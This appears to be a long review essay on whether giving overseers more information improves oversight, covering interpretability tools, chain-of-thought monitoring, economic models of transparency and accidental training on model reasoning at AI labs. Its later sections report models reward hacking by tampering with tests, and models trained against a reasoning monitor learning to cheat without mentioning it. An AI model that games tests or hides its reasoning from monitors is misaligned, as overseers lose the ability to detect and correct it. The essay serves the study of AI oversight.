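Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one of the options. The hint changed some answers, but in other cases the model would have chosen that option anyway. The transcripts looked alike, but asking the same question without the hint distinguished the two cases. Judges that read the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations gained at most 8%, and none of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned a hint. A probe trained on the activations partly distinguished the cases, scoring between 0.72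 and 0.87 where guessing scores 0.5, so the activations contained relevant information that the descriptions left out. Denamganaï examined only one position, just before the answer, and descriptions from other positions might have mentioned the hint.

A month later, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language from either the original document or descriptions of Qwen's own activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions under almost every phrasing of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the document, so a stronger judge would have less to gain from the descriptions.

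Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims by briefly rewarding the autoencoder for claims that another model could verify. When they applied this reward for longer, the descriptions became vague. Neither this change nor their other improvements helped the tool show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe results suggest that activations contain some of this information, at least in the two models tested.

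### Adding a tool to the transcript

Denamganaï's judge read the autoencoder's text in place of the transcript, whereas a real auditor would usually have both. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested that combination on mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused it.

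A judge saw the transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated how likely the change was to alter the model's behaviour. As the judge, Claude Opus 4.8 did no better with an autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an *activation oracle* (a model trained to answer questions about activations) than with the transcript alone. The overall result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, and when Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

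Some of the tools' outputs led the judges to the right answer, but others left out the relevant information or misled them, and the effects cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among changes that affected behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

These results are compatible with the successes on planted behaviours. A planted behaviour can show up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word, which a tool can point out. The cause of an ordinary mistake is often in the prompt, where the judge can already see it. But she can't see how it led to the mistake, and current tools rarely show this.

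Karvonen and colleagues did not let the judges rerun the model with a changed prompt, because that would have given them the answer. An auditor who can rerun the model should do so, because it is a more direct test than any of the three tools. But some questions can't be tested this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model's behaviour.

### Overload, misplaced trust and inaccurate tools

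An account of how a model produced an output can make a judge less accurate by giving her too much to read, persuading her when it shouldn't, or being wrong. Each problem has a different remedy, and some of these experiments help tell the problems apart.

Overload best explains the apartment results. The formula was exactly the one the model used, so inaccuracy was not the problem. Greater trust is also an unlikely explanation, because people who saw the simple formula did not follow the model noticeably more closely on ordinary apartments. In a later experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared, even though the formula was still on the screen. This is not conclusive, because the note may also have made people more suspicious of the prediction. People also corrected the model's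 mistakes better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model, perhaps because they had looked at the apartment before the formula could distract them.

Misplaced trust fits the results of Bansal and colleagues better than overload does. In a pilot with beer reviews, they compared explanations that highlighted only the words supporting the AI's answer with explanations that also highlighted words supporting the opposite answer. People were less likely to accept wrong recommendations with the second kind, even though it gave them more to read. Overload would have made them more likely to accept those recommendations. The highlights came directly from the weights of a simple model, so they did not misrepresent its reasons. In the main study, showing both sides only when the AI's confidence was low did not significantly improve accuracy.

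A fluent explanation can mislead an AI judge too. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak judges predict better, but strong judges did worse with them because they believed confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The fault in Denamganaï's experiment lay with the tool, not the judge or the task, because the same judge was almost always right when it chose among the same accounts with the transcript. Overload is also unlikely, since the autoencoder's text was short. Honesty steering in AuditBench was inaccurate in a different way. It often made models falsely admit to misbehaviour, and the agents then spent their time on false leads.

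According to *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (2026), LLM monitors often perform better with less information.

### Where reading the reasoning helps

Seeing the chain of thought gave monitors a large advantage in almost all of OpenAI's 24 test settings, which is the clearest evidence that an account of the process can help. When monitors spent more effort on a case, their accuracy also improved faster if they could see the chain of thought. The main exception was a test of whether a model's reasoning shows that it is trying to please the user, where monitors detected little.

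A chain of thought differs from the other accounts because the model writes it before the answer and uses it to work the answer out. An autoencoder's description comes from a separate model and doesn't influence the answer. Neither does a justification that a model writes afterwards.

OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint. Monitors detected more when they could read the new chain of thought each question prompted. They improved less when they saw only the model's reply, which suggests that the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

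A chain of thought can leave out factors that influenced the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues studied models that reason in writing and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with access to the reasoning.

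## How the overseen party reacts when the overseer sees more

In the experiments described so far, what the judge saw didn't affect the work under review. A wound doesn't heal faster when an assessor knows who had the drug, and a finished physics solution doesn't change when a monitor receives the reference answer. But people who know in advance what an overseer will see can change what they do, and Blackwell's theorem doesn't account for that.

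Economists have studied such reactions since the 1970s, mostly with models of an employer and a worker or a client and an expert. In some of these models, extra information makes people work harder. In others, it makes an expert ignore what he knows, or makes a worker stop trying. An important difference between the models is whether the overseer can bind herself in advance to a way of using the information. (AI models trained on their visible reasoning can also change their behaviour, without caring what anyone thinks of them.)

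### Holmström's informativeness principle

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) makes the best-known argument for more information. In its model, an employer cannot see a worker's effort, only a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. If she pays more for good results, the worker has a reason to try, but he also bears the risk of bad luck, and she has to pay him extra to accept it.

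Suppose she could also see a further signal *s* besides the result *x*. The signal is useful if the ratio

P(*x*, *s* | effort) / P(*x*, *s* | no effort)

changes with *s* for at least one result *x*. In other words, *s* has to reveal something about effort that the result does not already reveal. Figures on demand across an industry pass this test for a salesman with poor sales. He cannot influence demand, but the figures help to separate laziness from a weak market. A coin toss fails the test, and the employer can leave it out of the contract at no cost.

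*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) summarises Holmström's result that more information about the worker never harms the employer in this setting and, under mild assumptions, strictly helps her. This is because she commits to the contract before the work starts. If paying for some signal would encourage the wrong behaviour, she writes a contract that ignores that signal.

Many overseers cannot write such contracts. Voters have none with ministers, and a 1940 American law stops mutual funds from paying their managers extra for good returns. Ministers and fund managers are motivated largely by the overseer's opinion of their ability, because the overseer uses it to decide whether to keep them. Economists call these motives *career concerns*.

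### An expert who wants to look able

In Prat's model, an expert receives private evidence about the state of the world and then acts on the overseer's behalf. Able experts receive better evidence. The expert doesn't know whether he is able, but for the sake of his career he wants the overseer to think he is. The overseer may see his action, its consequence (whether the action turned out to be right), or both.

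In a made-up example, a council hires engineers to decide whether old bridges need strengthening. Seven bridges in ten are sound (state 0), and the rest are weak (state 1). Half the engineers are always right, and the other half are right 60% of the time. Engineers who follow their own judgement are therefore right 80% of the time on average (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6).

Suppose that the council sees each decision but will not learn the true state of the bridge until long after it has chosen whether to rehire the engineer. Able engineers pass 70% of bridges. The others pass only 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%, because most bridges are sound and so most of their mistakes are false alarms. If everyone acts honestly, the council should conclude:

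P(able | passed the bridge) = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.27) = 0.565

P(able | strengthened the bridge) = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.23) = 0.395

An engineer whose evidence points to a weak bridge has a 63% chance of being right, but he passes the bridge because doing so makes him look better. As more engineers do this, the council's estimate that an engineer who passes a bridge is able falls from 0.565 towards 0.5. That is still above 0.395, the estimate for an engineer who fails a bridge, so the remaining honest engineers also have a reason to switch. Eventually every engineer passes every bridge. They are right 70% of the time instead of 80%, and the council learns nothing about which of them are able.

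The engineers stay honest if the council also learns the state of the bridge before it decides whom to rehire. Of the engineers who are right, 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5% are able, and of those who are wrong, none are. These figures are the same whether an engineer strengthens the bridge or passes it, so he does best by being right as often as he can. If his evidence points to a weak bridge, strengthening it gives him an average reputation of 0.63 × 0.625, or about 0.39, compared with 0.37 × 0.625, or about 0.23, for passing it.

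Honesty becomes the engineer's better choice once the council learns the truth in about 51% of cases. An engineer who passes a bridge that looks weak has a reputation of 0.565 if the council never learns the truth and 0.23 on average if it does. Prat shows more generally that the more often an overseer sees consequences, the more freely she can look at actions without encouraging conformity.

### When seeing the action does harm anyway

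Experts do not always stay honest when the overseer can see the consequences of their decisions. Prat's 2004 working paper of the same title explains why, using the example of fund managers who choose between shares in large established companies and shares in small technology firms. Suppose each type of share is equally likely to do better and half the managers are able. An able manager always recognises when technology shares will do better, but at other times his evidence is no better than a coin toss. The other managers' evidence is never better than a coin toss.

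If the managers follow their evidence and the investor sees both the portfolio and how the shares performed, she should put these probabilities on a manager being able:

| Manager's choice | Technology shares did better | Established shares did better |
|---|---|---|
| Technology shares | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Established shares | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing technology shares never makes a manager look worse than choosing established ones, and it can make him look much better. He will therefore buy technology shares even when his evidence favours established ones. Because he ignores his evidence, he is right only half the time. If the investor sees only whether the choice succeeded, she puts the chance that the manager is able at 3/5 after a success and 2/5 after a failure. He then wants to succeed, so he follows his evidence and is right 5/8 of the time.

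The bridge and fund examples differ in how evenly ability helps. An able engineer is better than his colleagues at judging both sound and weak bridges, whereas an able fund manager is better only when technology shares are about to win. Prat's general condition makes this comparison exact. Write *p* for the probability of state 1, r₀ and r₁ for the experts' average accuracy in each state, and g₀ and g₁ for the able experts' advantage in accuracy over the others. When the overseer sees consequences as well as actions, honest behaviour can survive if and only if

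*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − r₀)/r₁ ≤ g₀/g₁ ≤ *p*/(1 − *p*) × r₀/(1 − r₁)

The condition holds for the engineers, where it gives 0.107 ≤ 1 ≤ 1.714. It fails for the fund managers, because g₀/g₁ is 0, which is below the lower limit of 2/3. It would hold for them if able managers were right at least 75% of the time, instead of 50%, when established shares were about to win.

When the condition holds, the overseer should look at the action, because the expert behaves as he would if she didn't look, and she learns more about his ability. When it fails, she should commit herself not to look. That commitment is hard to keep because once the expert has acted, looking can no longer influence what he did, so she always gains from it. According to Prat, she gains most from looking afterwards in the cases where she most needs to commit beforehand not to look.

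Whether experts lean towards conventional or unusual actions depends on what they know about their own ability. An expert who knows he is able may take an unusual action to show his confidence, and a weak expert may copy him. Prat found that the incentive to conform is weaker when experts have some idea of their own ability, but that his main results still hold. Experts may also conform to the overseer's opinion. In a model by the economist Canice Prendergast, a worker who can partly guess what his manager believes slants his report towards that belief. If the manager makes the worker's pay independent of the report, the worker reports honestly but makes as little effort as possible to find anything out.

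*Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) showed that letting the overseer see consequences can also do harm if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that strengthening a sound bridge wastes £1 million and passing a weak one costs £20 million. An engineer thinks a bridge has a 20% chance of being weak. The council would want him to strengthen it, because the expected loss is £0.8 million if he does and £4 million if he passes it. But an engineer who wants a record of being right will pass it, since he has an 80% chance of being right. Fox and Van Weelden also found that when one state of the world is likely enough beforehand, the overseer does best to see either the action or its consequence, but never both.

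Some existing rules fit Prat's argument. The US Supreme Court, in its 1974 ruling on President Nixon's tapes, reasoned that people who expect publication may "temper candor with a concern for appearances". Sweden, which has perhaps the strongest freedom-of-information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. Prat also cites a 1992 study in which American pension funds, whose investors discuss strategy with the managers, earned less on shares than mutual funds, whose investors mostly see returns. This evidence is weak because the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

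### Threats that a well-informed overseer cannot keep

In Prat's model, the overseer's extra information leads an expert to misuse his evidence, but effort plays no part. Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) shows how such information can make a worker try less. When an overseer can easily learn more about a worker's performance, she may find it harder to commit to the threat that made him work.

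In another made-up example, making an effort lowers a worker's payoff by 2, and keeping his job raises it by 10. Effort raises the chance that a project succeeds from 0.5 to 0.8. The employer knows only whether the project succeeded, and she dismisses any worker whose project fails, because a replacement would be better on average. Effort therefore raises the worker's chance of keeping his job by 0.3, which adds 3 to his expected payoff. This is more than the 2 he loses, so he makes the effort.

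Now suppose the employer can investigate each failure. In half of the cases, whether or not the worker tried, she learns that he is skilled enough to keep, and she forgives him. He now keeps his job with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 if he tries and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 if he doesn't. Effort is now worth 1.5 to him, less than it costs, so he stops trying and the success rate falls from 80% to 50%.

The employer acts sensibly each time she forgives a failure, because the project is over and dismissing a skilled worker would only cost her money. The harm comes from the worker knowing beforehand that she will forgive it. The employer would be better off if investigating were too expensive to be worthwhile.

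Learning the causes of failure does not always weaken effort. The table compares the two policies above with two others.

| Failures that the employer forgives | Chance of keeping the job with effort | Chance without effort | Value of effort to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 3 |
| Half of all failures, whether or not the worker tried | 90% | 75% | 1.5 |
| Failures from outside causes that ruin one project in ten | 90% | 60% | 3 |
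| Failures after a real effort | 100% | 50% | 5 |

Forgiving failures weakens the worker's incentive to try only when effort would have prevented them. If the employer forgives only failures with outside causes, the worker has as much reason to try as before and carries less risk. If the employer can verify effort, the worker has more reason to try. Both cases are consistent with Holmström's principle.

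*Fishing for Excuses and Performance Evaluation* (Larmande and Ponssard, 2014) works out when an employer who can commit to rules in advance should accept excuses for poor results. The test compares how likely a worker is to produce a valid excuse if he has tried and if he hasn't. In the made-up example, a forgiven failure has probability 0.10 with effort and 0.25 without, a ratio of 0.4. The ratio for all failures is also 0.4 (0.20 / 0.50), so among failures the excuse is no evidence of effort, and by this test the employer should not reward it. For failures with outside causes the ratio is 0.10 / 0.10 = 1, so she should reward the excuse, though less than a success, whose ratio is 1.6.

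Sometimes the employer has to pay the same for an excused failure as for a success, perhaps because an auditor corrects the figures and only the corrected result is verifiable. Accepting an excuse of intermediate value then makes sense only if the worker dislikes risk enough. Workers in the model also need time to build a case, and those who have neglected the job have more of it, which makes excuses less informative.

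Crémer's employer, by contrast, may know that an excuse is no evidence of effort and still accept it, because she learns from it that the worker is worth keeping. Crémer's later paper, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (2009), shows that reducing the flow of information can also give people a stronger incentive to reveal what they privately know.

### Blind evaluation as a form of commitment

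An overseer who can't promise to ignore a fact can sometimes arrange never to learn it. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) studies an evaluator who sees an imperfect signal of a project's quality. She can't commit in advance to a standard for accepting projects, but she can choose whether to learn the ability of the person behind each one.

An evaluator who knows people's ability is too lenient with the able and too strict with the rest, compared with the standard that would best balance choosing good projects against encouraging effort. A blind evaluator applies the same standard to everyone. This often encourages more effort, but she lacks information that would help her choose.

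The inspector who approved everything from maker A illustrates the first problem. Once A knows her policy, it can let its fault rate rise from 10% to just under 20% and she will still approve everything, because below 20% even a product that fails the test is more likely to be sound than faulty. Almost twice as many of A's products are then faulty, and she is right about only about 80% of them, so seeing the names no longer makes her more accurate. A maker with more than 80% faulty products also has little reason to improve, because she rejects them all, even those that pass the test.

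When the inspector cannot see the names, she follows the test for every product, so a sound product has an 80% chance of approval and a faulty one has 20%. If A let its fault rate rise from 10% to 20%, its approval rate would fall from 74% to 68%. Whether that deters A depends on how much A would save by being careless.

Taylor and Yildirim found that the evaluator prefers blind review when most candidates are able, when candidates gain a lot from acceptance, or when the signal of quality is precise. The last condition makes sense because a candidate's reputation adds less information when the signal is precise. Peer review is one of their applications. The experiment with the Nobel laureate's manuscript used a finished paper, so it could not test whether a laureate who expects lenient referees takes less care over his next one.

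Even a prejudiced evaluator can benefit from a blind audition. *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) models auditions in which the evaluator is biased against one group of applicants and chooses in advance whether to learn each applicant's ability and gender. If her bias is strong enough, she prefers a blind audition because it gives highly able applicants a strong incentive to prepare. A highly able woman also prefers the blind audition.

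### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members correctly believed that staff later erased the tapes, but staff had also kept typed transcripts. In October 1993, members discovered that the public would be able to read what they had said in private. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and it soon extended the policy to future meetings.

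Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Economic theory also gave a reason to expect some benefit. In a later model by Holmström, published in 1999, people work to build a reputation, and a worker's effort *a* in year *t* satisfies

g′(*a*) = Σ βˢ × h_ε / (h_t + *s* × h_ε), summed over *s* = 1, 2, 3, …

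Here g′ is how much the worker dislikes a little more effort, β is the weight he gives to next year compared with this one, h_ε is how precisely his output reveals his ability, and h_t is how precisely observers already know it. Effort rises with h_ε and falls with h_t. Publication should therefore make members prepare more, and newcomers should respond most because observers know least about them. If members also conform to protect their reputations, newcomers should again respond most.

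Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tested both predictions on the 19 members serving when the news broke. They compared transcripts from the four years before November 1993 with transcripts from the four years after. Discussions also changed with the state of the economy, so they checked whether newer members had changed more than experienced ones at the same meetings. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a statistical model to sort vocabulary into topics.

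They also analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. Members spend weeks preparing for the discussion of the economy, in which Greenspan said little. The discussion of policy is more spontaneous, and he opened it with his own proposal, so members had a clear position to agree with. The table shows how much more a member changed than a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the average before publication.

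| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Similarity of topics to the committee's average | −7% | +5.5% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting from Greenspan | not measured | +3.5% |

Newer members brought more data and a wider range of subjects to the discussion of the economy, which suggests they prepared better. In the discussion of policy, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and kept closer to the chairman's view. This fits the researchers' expectation that discipline would be strongest in the economic discussion and conformity in the policy discussion.

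Some of these results are firmer than others. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis on earlier meetings, as if the change had come in October 1990, and found almost no statistically significant effects. But the estimate for numbers in the discussion of the economy was about as large as the one for the real change, though too imprecise to be significant. The evidence on dissent comes from a model that predicts disagreement from the topics a member raised. When they instead used another researcher's direct reading of the transcripts, the estimated effect was in the same direction but not significant. These doubts apply less to the drop in questions and statements. Staff did edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which could have removed short remarks, but this would explain the table only if they had cut more from newer members.

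To weigh discipline against conformity, the researchers measured each member's influence by how closely the member's topics resembled what colleagues talked about later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, both on the committee and on Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that better preparation outweighed the loss of candour.

Conformity could produce part of this result. If newer members keep to subjects the committee regularly discusses, their topics will resemble their colleagues' at the next meeting even if nobody listened to them. That explanation fits less well within a single meeting, where the comparison is between a member's remarks on the economy and later remarks on policy. Newer members had become less like their colleagues when discussing the economy, but their influence on the committee rose by 2% to 7%, depending on the measure. Neither comparison shows whether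 the committee set interest rates any better.

The five-year delay fits Prat's advice to keep an action secret until its consequences are known, but some conformity appeared anyway. One possible reason is that the committee acts as a group. If a new member argues for a higher rate and the others don't adopt it, nobody finds out how it would have worked. Readers of the transcript can see that he disagreed, but they have only indirect evidence of whether he was right.

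### Workers who hid their best methods

The Federal Reserve's members were protecting their reputations as experts. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) found a similar reaction among factory workers who had little reputation to gain. Bernstein studied a plant in southern China, then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory. Managers had a clear view across floors as long as several football fields and tracked output through whiteboards, computer terminals and real-time reports.

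Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the production lines, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Their co-workers quickly taught them a "ton of little tricks" for working faster, and taught them to stop using them whenever a manager or customer came into sight. One job was to attach metal covers with barcode stickers to circuit boards. The official method was to fit each cover by hand and scan its barcode afterwards. Workers preferred to put the stickers on the covers in batches and scan them first. One student estimated that this made applying them at least four times faster.

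The workers earned a flat rate for each shift, so working faster earned them nothing extra. They hid their methods because explaining them to managers took time and managers might reprimand them for breaking the rules. As a result, output fell on the lines that managers were watching. Bernstein called this a reverse Hawthorne effect, after the idea that people work better when they know somebody is studying them.

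The open layout helped workers hide what they were doing, because managers wore hats of particular colours and workers could see them coming from far away. The whiteboard figures were also less reliable than they looked. One student noticed that a colleague wrote down 240 phones every hour without checking the computer, because managers came over to complain whenever the actual number missed the target.

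Bernstein then ran a field experiment in which some lines worked behind curtains. Even this modest increase in group privacy produced a significant and lasting improvement in performance, which supports the claim that watching lowered output. He attributes the improvement to several things, including fewer distractions and more freedom to experiment, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from workers hiding their methods.

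Like Prat's experts, the workers did what the overseer expected while she was watching, but for different reasons. Prat's expert abandons his own judgement because the overseer will infer his ability from what he does. The factory's managers objected to departures from the written procedure, whatever they revealed about ability, and could not easily tell a useful shortcut from a harmful one. More accurate output figures would not have solved this unless the managers were also willing to let workers choose their own methods.

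Privacy can also hide things that managers have good reason to know. Some workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves, and some inspectors checked two phones at once. To meet their targets, lines also used more people than the plan allowed. One student counted 17 people at 13 stations, and supervisors sent the extra workers away before important visitors arrived. A curtain makes it easier to hide how many people a line uses, even though managers can still see how many phones it produces.

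## Letting the training process grade a model's written reasoning

Bernstein's factory workers hid their shortcuts because managers might reprimand them. Training an AI model on scores from a grader that reads its chain of thought can cause similar concealment, even if the model has no such motive.

### How the score reaches the reasoning

Companies train reasoning models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In each attempt, called an episode, the model writes a chain of thought and then acts, for instance by editing a program. A high score strengthens the reasoning along with the action, even if the grader saw only the action. But reasoning gains nothing extra from looking innocent unless that affects the score.

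In a made-up example, a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests only 40% of the time, while cheating always passes. The grader gives one point for a pass. In one version of the training, the grader sees only the test result. In the other, it also reads the chain of thought and deducts a point if the reasoning mentions cheating.

| What happens in the episode | Average score if the grader sees only the result | Average score if the grader also reads the reasoning |
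|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheating that the reasoning mentions | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating that the reasoning does not mention | 1 | 1 |

Both versions reward cheating, but when the grader sees only the result, a model loses nothing by writing openly about it, so the monitor will find many of the cheats and the developers can fix the task. When the grader also reads the reasoning, the highest-scoring behaviour is cheating without mentioning it, which the monitor can't see. Deducting points for cheating that appears in the reasoning may still do some good, because honest attempts now score better than open cheating. If the model hardly ever cheats without mentioning it, it may learn to attempt the task honestly before it learns to hide its cheating.

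The information barrier therefore belongs between the monitor and the grader. The monitor can read everything, as long as the grader receives neither the reasoning nor the monitor's assessment of it.

### The OpenAI experiment behind the rule

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes what happened when OpenAI tried both arrangements. The researchers first monitored one of the company's most advanced models while it trained on programming tasks. The model had found two ways of cheating that worked in nearly every task. A monitor based on GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions and final outputs.

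A monitor that good looks like an obvious addition to the reward. To test this, the researchers trained a less advanced model on tasks where it could tamper with the tests, although its instructions forbade this. They could detect the tampering automatically, without the monitor. They rewarded one version of the model for passing the tests and another for passing them without triggering a monitor that read its chain of thought.

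The version trained against the monitor solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the version trained without it. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of that cheating, compared with nearly all of the other version's.

The pressure was purely beneficial early in training, so the researchers could have kept the gains by stopping in time. They knew when the benefit ended only because they had built an independent measure of cheating into the tasks. Developers who train a model on many kinds of work have no such measure for most of it, and they can't tell from the monitor's reports alone whether the model has stopped cheating or has only stopped mentioning it.

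The experiment's monitor was weaker than it could have been, because it saw the model's reasoning but not its actions. The cheats were also simple enough to need little reasoning. A complicated deception may be harder to carry out without writing about it, though Baker and colleagues expect models to need less written reasoning as they improve.

They recommended that developers leave the chain of thought unrestricted and accept a model that is slightly less capable or more expensive to run, a tradeoff they called a monitorability tax. A company that doesn't want customers to read the raw reasoning can have a separate model summarise it. Developers can also use the monitor as a filter after training, discarding any flagged answer and asking for another. This avoids training the model on the monitor's verdict, but it can leave users without an answer. Halfway through training, the ordinary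 model often failed to produce an acceptable answer in 32 attempts.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted a version of the rule. OpenAI says it puts no direct pressure on the style or content of the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the published description of Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

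### A score for monitorability

To learn whether training has damaged the chain of thought, a developer needs a measure that works for different models and at different stages of training. Accuracy won't do. If a model misbehaves in 1% of episodes, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's monitorability results, multiply the two rates that balanced accuracy averages:

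monitorability score = share of episodes with the behaviour that the monitor flags × share of other episodes that it leaves alone

A monitor scores 0 if it flags nothing or flags everything, and 0.25 if it decides by coin toss. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change just because a model misbehaves more or less often.

To compute it, researchers need to know what the model really did. Some tests give the model an impossible programming task, so a pass proves that the model cheated. Others use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solution methods, and check whether the monitor can find one of those methods in the reasoning behind a correct answer. Another group adds something to the prompt, such as a hint, and checks whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer.

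The hint tests can overstate how well a monitor detects a hint's influence. In an example from the paper, a model without a hint guesses among four options, so it picks a given option 25% of the time. When a hint points to that option, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the option 85% of the time. The researchers observe only the 25% and the 85%, from which they can infer that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85 matching answers. They give the monitor a perfect detection score if it flags that many. The hint actually caused 80 of the 85, so a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get a perfect score.

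To check that the score could detect damage, Guan and colleagues caused some on purpose. When they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, its score dropped sharply. When they penalised any mention of three particular topics, including cheating on tasks, the score fell slightly in just one of 13 evaluations. They suspect the effect was small because those topics seldom came up in training.

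The second result is reassuring for a developer who has accidentally applied narrow pressure, because the damage did not spread to unrelated reasoning. But it also means that an average over many tests can barely change while the reasoning becomes less informative about what the grader penalised. Tests that omitted impossible programming tasks would not have detected the damage.

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the code for calculating the score (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so developers outside OpenAI can now track the same measure.

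### Exposed reasoning at Anthropic

Both companies broke their own rules against grading the reasoning. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes, which involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the code included a preference model, an AI model trained to score how good a response is.

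The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it went unnoticed through more than one release. It also affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases. A separate fault had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of Claude Opus 4 had also reached the training signal, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

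Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to work on something without writing about it. The company's tests gave mixed results. In one, the model had to complete a hidden task alongside an ordinary one. Earlier models had almost never done this undetected while writing long chains of thought, but Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. In another, the model had to protect a password through a long conversation and did worse than Opus 4.6.

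These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the error, because Opus 4.6 was also trained with it and the models differ in many other ways. A proper control would be a second copy of Mythos Preview, trained identically but without the error. Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved as many as before. This is good evidence that the wording did not carry a hidden code, at least in mathematics, but a paraphrase test cannot detect reasoning that the model never wrote down.

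The immediate damage was probably modest because, as Redwood points out, Anthropic's case for the safety of its models relies little on the chain of thought. Anthropic writes that monitoring a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal whether the model is attempting harm. Redwood's larger complaint is that a company that cannot keep the reasoning away from the grader may also fail to keep other safety tests out of training, and will trust their results more than it should.

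Redwood suggests a cheap precaution, which is to read the exact input to the grader in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ = 0.9998

so the check would almost certainly have worked, provided the person doing it knew what to look for. For an error that affects one episode in 10,000, the same check succeeds only about 1% of the time. An automatic test can cover far more episodes. It alters the chain of thought, leaves the rest of the episode as it was, and records whether the score changes. Redwood guesses that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of someone's time, and building a process to prevent it a couple of weeks. It has no inside knowledge of how Anthropic organises this work, so these figures are rough.

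### OpenAI's disclosure and Redwood's calculation

In the same post, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on apparently having kept its models' reasoning out of training. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had been reading that reasoning. It found the cases by scanning earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect such exposure automatically. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected graders scored 1.5% of episodes. That is a smaller share than at Anthropic, but it is hard to tell how much training was involved in either case, because neither company publishes the total.

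According to Redwood Research, which saw an early draft and asked for changes, OpenAI offered several kinds of evidence that the reasoning was still informative. Graders that had read the chain of thought agreed with graders that had not about as often as two graders that had not read it agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. The affected models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the relevant stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking, which would have been a far larger job.

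Finally, the company ran experiments that deliberately let graders influence the chain of thought. All but one exposed more samples to this influence than the accident had in any released model. The properties the researchers tracked, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially.

Redwood's reviewer concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. He put the chance that the training had taught them to leave out alarming statements, such as a mention of wanting power, at perhaps 3%. But he also showed how OpenAI's checks could all fail to detect such a change.

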